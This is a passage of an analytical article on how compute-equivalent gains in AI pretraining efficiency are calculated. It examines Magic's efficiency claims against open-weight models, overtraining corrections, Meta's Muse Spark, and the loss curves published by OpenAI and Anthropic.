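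For the other calculation, the company runs the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the 2025 model. If the 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model's performance, the gain is 2.5. Both calculations measure the gain at the performance the 2026 recipe reaches, but for runs of different sizes. The one at 10²⁵ FLOP also needs a shorter extension of the 2025 curve, to 2.5 times the 2025 model's compute instead of ten times.

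Davidson prefers the 2.5 figure for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates while hardware stays roughly constant. In many models of this, progress accelerates if a ratio r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. With hardware constant, a company could run a new algorithm only on about as much compute as the old one, so a gain that relies on tripled compute would overstate what the algorithm contributes.

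In the example, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers the yearly growth rate of efficiency by 24%, from ln 3.33 = 1.20 to ln 2.5 = 0.92. An estimate of r = 1.2 would drop to 0.91, which would reverse the forecast, while an estimate of 1.5 would drop to 1.14, which would leave the forecast unchanged.

The correction is fairly small because compute only tripled between the two models. If both recipes follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the gain in this example is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.26. Tripling compute therefore multiplies the gain by 1.33, while a thousandfold increase would multiply it by six. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow between a discovery and its measurement. Both this and the idea that rumoured gains of "10x/year" come from the first calculation are guesses about company practice.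 The post includes a request for companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Under the same power-law assumption, the example also implies a gain of about 2.1 at the level of the 2025 model. Reaching that level with the 2026 recipe would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### One company's curve against four open-weight models

Magic, a startup developing coding agents, reports a much larger gain in its research update *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in reporting a large gain. The post presents algorithmic efficiency as the way for a small team to compete with laboratories that have far more chips, and it ends with a recruitment pitch.

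Magic ran its current training recipe at four scales, from about 10²¹ to 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured the loss in bits per byte on held-out text, and fitted a curve. It then plotted four open-weight models as single points on the same graph. Each gain is the open model's training compute divided by the compute at which the fitted curve reaches that model's loss.

| Baseline model | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain on private code | Gain on research papers | Gain on math solutions |
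|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10²⁴ | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.55 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2.95 × 10²⁴ | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 6.60 × 10²⁴ | 47 | 35 | 15 |

The comparison measures gains at the older model's performance level and uses no baseline curve. The matching points on Magic's own curve lie between about 3.5 × 10²² and 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside the range of its runs, so the gains in the table don't depend on extrapolation.

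Comparing two runs directly gives a similar result. On private code, a Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP has a loss of 0.202 bits per byte, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro to three decimals. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 61 times as much compute, whereas the fitted curve gives a gain of 48. The curve need not pass exactly through each run, and a difference of about 0.001 bits per byte is enough to explain the gap.

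The choice of text matters more. When Magic split its research papers by subject, the gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 120 on computer science, 48 on engineering, 29 on physics and 21 on mathematics, with the same models and training compute in all four cases. Magic chose its data to suit coding and AI research, so the high gain on computer science papers partly reflects that choice. A developer who wanted a general-purpose model would care about other texts too. Magic does test its recipe on 167 domains, including low-priority ones such as local news and sports.

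The gain of 127 over DeepSeek V4 Pro is the hardest to interpret. The test text consists of worked solutions to private math problems, written by Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, and filtered for correct answers. A recipe whose training data includes a lot of similar model-written reasoning would have an advantage on this text. DeepSeek V4 Pro also does poorly on it for its compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra reached a much lower loss (0.619, against 0.678 for DeepSeek) with about two thirds of the compute. The gain over Nemotron is only 15, so much of the 127 comes from choosing a baseline that is weak on this kind of text.

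As precautions, Magic removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data, prepared the test text with different software from its training text, and had another company, Fireworks, check the open models' scores. Some of the test text from the internet may have been in the open models' training data, which would make the reported gains too low. The result is hard for outsiders to reproduce because the private code comes from Magic's own codebase and from code it acquired from other startups.

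In another chart in the post, Magic rates its current recipe at 505 times the efficiency of its late-2024 recipe and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 5.6 times, which implies a gain of 90 over DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost twice the figure for code. The 505 is roughly the product of three successive gains, 1.9, 11 and 24, but Magic does not name the text or the performance level used to calculate it. The title's "more than 10x" is the safest number in the post, since every gain in the charts for code, math solutions and research papers is at least 12.

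Models with equal loss did not perform equally well after further training. Magic gave two of its models a short course of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers are right. On private competition problems, the model that had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on code then solved 31%, compared with 65% for the finished DeepSeek model. Magic presumes that the other companies used orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't disprove the pretraining gain. But matching the finished model would cost more than the matching pretraining run, which cost about $0.5 million.

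### Projecting the cost of a better model

Magic's largest run cost about $4 million and reached a loss of 0.194 on code, lower than any of the four open models. According to the post, training a model this capable with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe would cost more than $100 million. This gain is measured at the new model's loss, so unlike the gains in the table, it requires a baseline scaling curve, and Magic has only one data point for DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe.

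The simplest estimate assumes that the gain stays constant. With a gain of 48, DeepSeek's recipe would need 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of about $190 million. But that gain applies at a loss of 0.202, and using it at 0.194 assumes that the two recipes have parallel scaling curves. The claim has some margin, because any gain above 25 at the lower loss would put the cost above $100 million.

The smaller DeepSeek model allows a crude check of the projected cost of more than $100 million. From V4 Flash to V4 Pro, compute grows 3.8-fold and the loss on code falls from 0.206 to 0.202. A straight line through these two points on a logarithmic compute axis reaches 0.194 at about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would mean a gain of 85 and a cost of about $340 million. Real scaling curves flatten, which would raise the cost further. The published losses have only three decimals, so gains from about 40 to 320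 are consistent with them. DeepSeek also trained Flash on far more tokens per parameter than Pro, so the two models don't lie on the scaling curve of a single recipe. The projection looks reasonable, but how far the true cost would exceed $100 million is unknown.

Magic notes that the projection does not account for how much data exists. If DeepSeek kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 94 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion it used for V4 Pro.

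### Overtraining in the open-weight baselines

One objection is that DeepSeek overtrained its model to make it cheaper to run, so Magic's gain includes compute that DeepSeek spent for another purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 48.9 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 675 tokens per active parameter, compared with the usual compute-optimal ratio of 20.

With these numbers, Hoffmann and colleagues' original loss formula implies that a compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 9.67 × 10²⁴, a factor of about 1.3. By this formula, overtraining explains little of the factor of 48.

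The small penalty factor depends on rounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. At this level of loss, the original constants put the optimum near 120 tokens per parameter, so 675 doesn't look extreme. The corrected constants put the optimum near 18, which raises the penalty to about 3. The results below divide each gain on code by the penalty for its baseline.

| Baseline model | Tokens per active parameter | Published gain on code | After correction, original constants | After correction, corrected constants |
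|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 675 | 48 | 38 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2,400 | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 490 | 31 | 26 | 12 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 360 | 47 | 42 | 21 |

Overtraining alone therefore can't explain the gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it may explain more of it than the original formula suggests. The gain over V4 Flash is less certain and might fall below 10.

Neither set of constants suits these models well. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models and to runs far smaller than DeepSeek's. The best number of tokens per active parameter could be quite different in a model that activates only some of its parameters. The correction also assumes that Magic's own models are compute-optimal. Magic lists their total compute but not their parameters or tokens. If it overtrained them too, part of the penalty cancels and the table's correction is too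 large.

### Muse Spark against Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* reported a gain of the same kind. Over nine months, the company had rebuilt its pretraining recipe, changing the architecture, optimization and data. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models trained with the new recipe and compared the FLOP needed to reach a specific level of performance. The new recipe reached the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

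As in Magic's comparison, the newer recipe has a curve and the older one is a finished model, so this is a gain at the old level. Meta knows Maverick's training compute exactly, which removes one source of error. But its post gives the gain only as "over an order of magnitude" and doesn't specify the performance measure or the size of the small models. If none of them was as good as Maverick, Meta had to extrapolate the new recipe's curve to find the compute needed to match it, and any error in the slope would carry over into the gain.

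The choice of Maverick also limits the figure, because a comparison with a company's own previous model measures how much that company improved, including any mistakes it fixed. Meta adds that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no number in its post.

Magic gives a gain of 3.3 for Muse Spark over Kimi K2, and 2.5 for Kimi K3. It offers these figures as indications, because it tested only openly available base models. If Muse Spark has a gain of more than 10 over Maverick and 3.3 over Kimi K2, then Kimi K2's recipe would be at least three times as efficient as Maverick's. That is possible, but the two gains may refer to different texts and performance levels, so their ratio may mean little.

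The same caution applies to ranking Magic against the newer recipes. Dividing its gain of 31 over Kimi K2 on code by 3.3 and 2.5 suggests gains of about 9 over Muse Spark and 12 over Kimi K3, respectively. Magic's lead therefore looks larger against the older open-weight baselines than it would against more recent recipes.

### What OpenAI's loss history leaves out

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models (models that have finished pretraining but had no later training) from GPT-3.5 onward. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for common safety standards. OpenAI measured log-perplexity, or loss per token, on held-out text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model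 that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, all measured on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

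A sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss falls is not a compute-equivalent gain of seven. With a fixed recipe and compute growing by the same factor each year, a power law predicts that loss will fall more slowly each year. A faster fall could come from a better recipe, faster growth in compute, or a change in how OpenAI measured the loss, and release dates are not enough to distinguish these causes.

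Calculating a gain would require the training compute of each model and a scaling curve for an older recipe on the same text. The next table shows how much the result depends on these missing quantities, using invented values for them. The baseline is GPT-4's recipe, and the fall in loss is the reported one, from 0.91 to 0.76.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Assumed scaling exponent | Extra compute GPT-4's recipe would need | Gain if the later model used 3 times GPT-4's compute | Gain if it used 10 times |
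|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 95 times | 32 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 19 times | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 17 times | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 6.2 times | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The same two losses could result from a gain of 32 or from a recipe that got worse. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would supply the last two columns. The plot would still lack a baseline curve unless some of the models share a recipe and differ only in scale.

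Cotra and Denain also discuss what further data would help explain the acceleration. One rival explanation depends partly on compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together, and says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before that. The company may then have applied two years of ordinary research at once and increased its compute several times in quick succession. The loss would then fall abruptly even if researchers had been finding improvements at a steady pace. This explanation is unproven, but the published losses can't rule it out.

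The measurements may also contain errors. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the losses may not be adjusted for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

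### Anthropic's curve and the role of reinforcement learning

Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a series from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

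Neither curve can serve as a baseline for the other. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only their shapes are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. A horizontal line from one curve to the other would connect models that nobody has shown to perform equally well.

Loss also leaves out part of what companies now spend compute on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan observed that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but hardly changed loss. Such an improvement has a gain of about 1 when measured by loss,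 but could have a very large one when measured by benchmark scores.

The capability index shows no break in early 2026, and neither does a similar index from METR. Three METR researchers suggest, in a research note of 5 December that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in that skill could help explain why benchmark scores rose in years when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. Mowshowitz reads the data in much the same way, since GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 nearly three years earlier. If so, a gain calculated from benchmarks would be much larger for those years than one calculated from loss.

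### Errors in the compute of Claude models

Even with a good baseline curve, outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most closed models. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, both said in December 2026 that outside estimates for Claude had usually been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quotes McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

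An error in a model's estimated training compute changes the calculated gain by the same factor. Overestimating the compute understates the model's own gain, but overstates the gain of later models measured against it. Suppose outsiders believe a certain Claude model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, when it really took 10²⁶. If an older recipe would need 10²⁷ FLOP to match it, they calculate a gain of 2 instead of 10. If a later model matches it with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they calculate a gain of 10 instead of 2.

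The errors cancel in a comparison between two Claude models if outsiders overestimated the training compute of both by the same factor, but not if the estimates became worse over time. For example, if outsiders had the right figure for a 2025 model but overestimated the compute of its 2026 successor fivefold, they would understate the gain between the two models by a factor of five. Analyses of catch-up progress that use estimated compute have the same weakness.

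The 10²⁶ figure is also imprecise. It covers most but not all of the year's releases, and a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest Claude models could have used more. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. A gain measured by pretraining loss should count only pretraining compute, so using the total would make the newer model look less efficient than it is.

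Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家, but McCandlish acknowledges that the company can't see its competitors' training data. An upper limit on Claude's training compute would give a lower bound on its gain over an earlier Anthropic recipe if the company published that recipe's scaling curve on the same text.
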